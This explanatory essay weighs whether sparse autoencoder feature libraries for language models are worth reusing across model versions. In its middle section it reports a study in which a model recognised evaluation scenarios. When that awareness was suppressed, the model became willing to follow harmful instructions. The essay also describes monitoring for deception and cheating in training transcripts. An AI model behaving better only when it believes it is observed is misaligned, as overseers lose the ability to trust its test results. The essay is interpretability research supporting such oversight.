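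Such labels describe only the text on which a latent fires, and finding out what the latent does takes more work. If a researcher strengthened each of 37 million latents and collected ten answers of 200 tokens, the studied model would have to generate 74 billion tokens. On a frontier model, this would probably cost far more than the labels.

Human attention is even scarcer. An automatic system wrote most of the feature labels in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The researchers wrote their own labels only for selected features of interest.

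### How quickly models change

There may be little time to build a library before the next model arrives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Anthropic then published cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, followed by the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The gaps were 21, 24 and 39 days.

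A team could train and label a few SAEs in that time. A suite covering every layer would be much harder to finish, and by then the model might no longer be the newest. But a new model name doesn't show whether the developer pretrained a new model or trained an existing one further, and an old SAE is much more likely to work in the second case.

Open models change more slowly. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and its page for a next-generation model, *Gemma 4 31B*, was online by July 2026. The *Gemma Scope* developer page still offers the original dictionaries to people who work with Gemma 2.

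### What laboratories reuse

Anthropic appears to train a new SAE for each model it studies closely, then use it on several checkpoints of that model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint taken during post-training and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. It then used the SAE to find which features had strengthened between an early checkpoint and the final model.

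On tests that tempted the model to misbehave, several of the ten features that had strengthened most were for fake or fictional content. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests, so Anthropic weakened these and related features to see how it would behave if it were less aware of being tested. The most common failure was that it became willing to follow harmful instructions. The SAE helped find a problem that the model's ordinary test scores could have hidden.

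Later cards use similar methods. Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4.6 using SAE features, attribution graphs (which trace how features affect one another) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on recurring methods and another on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning. According to a summary of the card called *White-Box Interpretability*, the SAE came from a post-training snapshot of that model, about two-thirds of the way through the network. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated system that checked samples of training transcripts using SAE features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress.

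The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, describes a similar procedure, in which researchers used contrasting pairs of prompts to find SAE features for a preset list of concerns. They can reuse such prompts with a new SAE even if none of its latents match the old ones. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still has a section on analysing the model's internals. The procedure and the list of concepts to look for therefore seem to carry over between Anthropic's models, while the SAE itself carries over between snapshots of one model.

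For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind started each chat-model SAE from the corresponding base-model SAE, then trained it on answers generated by the chat model. They say this made training faster and let them compare the two sets of latents directly. The base-model SAEs started from random weights, not from the Gemma 2 dictionaries.

The team reused much more of the earlier project's engineering. It adapted the training code and the tutorial, and kept the learning rate, the batch size and the arrangement of chips for single-layer SAEs. It also released some SAEs trained with several seeds, so researchers can check how repeatable the features are without training their own.

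Even so, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has given fundamental research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority. The team still hopes others will find the suite useful. McDougall and colleagues want to see it applied to debugging strange behaviour and tracing circuits, but are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

OpenAI reused its dictionary for the base version of GPT-4o in its study of emergent misalignment, but that study doesn't show whether the company uses SAEs routinely when it tests new models.

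Different teams can also build separate libraries for closely related models. Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for the base version of Qwen3-8B. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B. The second team trained its SAEs on public text and covered attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. The two teams probably worked in parallel, so the second team did not necessarily decide against reuse. But anyone who wants to combine the labels for Qwen3-8B would first have to match latents between the two suites.

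### When an old library is worth inheriting

An old library is worth reusing if adapting and rechecking it takes fewer resources than building a new one, or if it contains something a new one can't provide. This test and the judgements below about each part of a library are inferences from the published evidence.

The owner usually won't know in advance whether an old dictionary will transfer. Let b be the cost of building and labelling a new library, a the cost of adapting and rechecking the old one, t the cost of a quick trial, and p the chance that the old library passes it. Running the trial first is cheaper on average if

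t + p·a + (1 − p)·b < b, which simplifies to t < p(b − a)

If adapting an old library costs 40% as much as rebuilding it, and the library has a one-in-four chance of passing a trial, the trial is worth running when it costs less than 15% of a rebuild. Measuring how well an old SAE fits a fine-tuned model should cost far less than that. So should fitting a simple map to a separately trained model and checking whether it matches the right texts.

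SAE weights are often worth keeping when the new model is a further-trained version of the old one. The brief repair of the Mistral-7B SAE and Google DeepMind's practice with Gemma 3 both support this. The case for reusing weights is weaker when the new model was trained separately. Stitching saved up to 50% of the training computation in small models, not counting the computation needed to collect activations. If running the model takes most of the computation at frontier scale, the overall saving could be much smaller or larger than 50%, depending on how much less text the adapted SAE needs.

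**Labels.** With the figures assumed above, scoring an old label takes 14 passages, while writing and scoring a new one takes 38. Rechecking every old label and replacing those that fail is cheaper than writing all new ones if fewer than about 63% fail. But little money is at stake, and a new label might be more precise than an old one that passes. Automatic labels are therefore worth keeping mostly when the latents keep their numbers and the owner needs continuity. Labels that people have checked by steering, or by reading hundreds of examples, are more valuable. The owner could use the classifier that predicts stability from a single run to choose which entries people should check this way.

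Evaluation sets are probably the most reusable part of a library. Each set contains prompts that bring out a concept and harmless prompts on the same subject. The prompts are plain text, so they work with any tokenizer and with dictionaries of any width or type. Researchers can use them to find a deception feature in a new SAE, set the cutoff for an alarm and check whether a steering vector still works.

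Sets of test prompts can still go out of date. In one set of 100 test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test. Those scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. An old set of prompts could therefore end up measuring whether a model recognises the prompts, instead of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Someone who inherits such a set would need to add fresh examples and keep some of them out of training data.

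Google DeepMind's reuse of its training code is direct evidence that software can outlast the dictionaries it was written for. Websites and programs that collect examples, run interventions or display features can too. These tools need maintenance to stay useful, since a new architecture may store activations in different places. Good records of failed settings would also help a rebuild avoid repeating the same mistakes.

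If an old model is gone, rebuilding the dictionary can't recover which features fired on a fixed set of prompts. A record made at the time could show when a behaviour first appeared, even if nobody was asking about it then. However, the record contains only what the old dictionary could detect. Keeping the model itself is better, because researchers can then apply new methods to it.

At four bytes per weight, Gemma Scope 2's trillion weights take up about 4 terabytes, while the data stored during the project took up over 27,000 times as much. A developer could therefore keep the models, dictionaries, prompts and training text and delete most of the activations, since it could generate them again later. Only the developer can do this for closed models, so if it deleted a model, outside researchers could no longer check old findings about it.

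### Whether libraries would help later AI researchers

AI systems may do much of the interpretability work on future models. They could read far more labels than people can and use an old library in ways its builders never planned. They could also build a new library more cheaply, which weakens the case for reusing an old one.

A library built now could serve as practice material for automated interpreters. The InterpAgent paper suggests that an AI system could test and revise the many public explanations on Neuronpedia. But language models wrote most of those explanations, so an interpreter trained to reproduce them would learn their mistakes, and there is often no agreed right answer to check the explanations against.

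Models with planted behaviours would make better practice material, because the researchers know what the interpreter should find. A library could include such models, their dictionaries, and records of interventions that worked or failed. It could also include labels that scored well but turned out to be wrong, so that an interpreter learns when to doubt a plausible description. Such a library would probably be more useful than millions of unchecked labels, and it could be much smaller. No experiment has yet tested whether training on an inherited library makes an interpreter better at studying a new model.

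A library can also provide a baseline for comparing versions. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers used a fixed dictionary to see which features had changed during training, so differences between SAEs weren't mistaken for changes in the model. Feature activations barely changed on documents like those used in pretraining but changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, mostly for features that represented the format of a conversation.

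If the old model is still available, researchers can make this comparison later without having built a library in advance, either by running both versions' activations through one SAE or by training a crosscoder on them. A baseline also doesn't show that nothing dangerous has appeared. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison found no strengthened features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic says its experiments are "far from airtight", and the dictionary might not have contained the right features.

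Old dictionaries are already useful for developing better methods. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares new kinds of dictionary with the Gemma Scope SAEs from 2024. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures reconstruction in 44 SAEs from several public suites, including suites for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama and GPT-2. With public SAEs, researchers can check whether a problem occurs across different training recipes without training dozens of their own.

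Research of this kind doesn't require a detailed library for every frontier model. A varied collection from a few open models may be enough, and people can keep using it long after those models are surpassed. Google DeepMind plans for ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, to switch from its 2024 suite to the new one, which suggests that old dictionaries will also lose users as newer ones appear. But an old dictionary can still serve as a standard comparison, which is useful partly because it doesn't change.

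#### Turnover and replacement

New models arrive so often that there is good reason not to label everything in advance. If the next model arrives in three weeks, people may never look at most entries for the current one. A library is more worthwhile if many releases come from the same base model, because one set of latents could then be used for all of them. Outsiders can't judge how long a library is likely to last unless developers say which releases share a base.

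Cheap automatic labelling further weakens the case for a library. An AI researcher could label only the latents that fired during an investigation, using the new model's own text. This would avoid outdated labels and cost less than maintaining millions of entries. It would work less well for rare behaviours that the researcher doesn't know how to trigger. There, old prompts and a record of earlier findings could spare the researcher a long search, even if every latent needed a new label.

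Another method may also replace ordinary SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 already includes transcoders, which learn to reproduce what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing its activations, and are better suited to tracing circuits. But an old dictionary can still help train a new kind. McDougall and colleagues used single-layer SAEs as the starting point for dictionaries that span several layers, and the directions remained fairly similar to the originals after training.

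Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that summarises a whole conversation turn. If an ordinary SAE has 50 latents active per token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 activations to examine. The new version averages the residual stream over the answer first, so it produces about 50.

In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model judged that the averaged SAE gave the better overall description 77% of the time. The ordinary SAE was better at identifying a particular turn among ten candidates, with 95% accuracy against 74%, because its features often captured specific words. Labels from an ordinary SAE wouldn't automatically apply to the averaged one, but researchers could test both on the same conversations.

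Other methods don't need a feature dictionary. Barez and colleagues discuss LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Activation oracles work similarly. If these methods become reliable, AI researchers could ask what an activation contains without searching a list of latents. They would still need to check the answers, and could use a library's tested examples to do so. A dictionary also lets researchers remove one direction and measure the effect, whereas a fluent answer may not correspond to anything the studied model uses.

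#### Doubts about practical value

Reusing a library saves nothing if a simpler method would have worked better. This concern has influenced Google DeepMind's research plans. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported that probes built from SAE latents did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar types of text. A linear probe uses the activations directly, so it needs labelled examples of the concept but no dictionary.

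McDougall and colleagues still list comparisons between SAEs and simple baselines as an open problem. Anthropic notes that many SAE features describe syntax or particular words and have little to do with safety. To monitor for one known behaviour, a developer should probably try a linear probe before training an SAE.

One argument for SAEs is that they can help when researchers don't yet know what to look for. The list of strengthened features pointed to awareness of testing in the Sonnet 4.5 study and to a toxic persona in OpenAI's study. Researchers could then test these leads by changing the activations. Anthropic still calls SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" and uses the features it finds to monitor other transcripts.

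*Qwen-Scope* makes a broader case for the usefulness of sparse feature dictionaries. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. They also used features to classify toxic text, create safety training data and discourage repetitive answers. The steering examples show that steering can work, but a few chosen cases can't establish how often it does or whether a simpler method would work as well.

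Some of these uses don't need labels. Qwen-Scope compares benchmarks by recording which latents each question activates. If a small group of questions activates nearly all the latents that the full benchmark does, many of the remaining questions may be redundant. A newly trained SAE could do this as well as an old one. Comparing results from several years apart would be harder, because a different dictionary could change the number of activated latents even if the questions and the model stayed the same.
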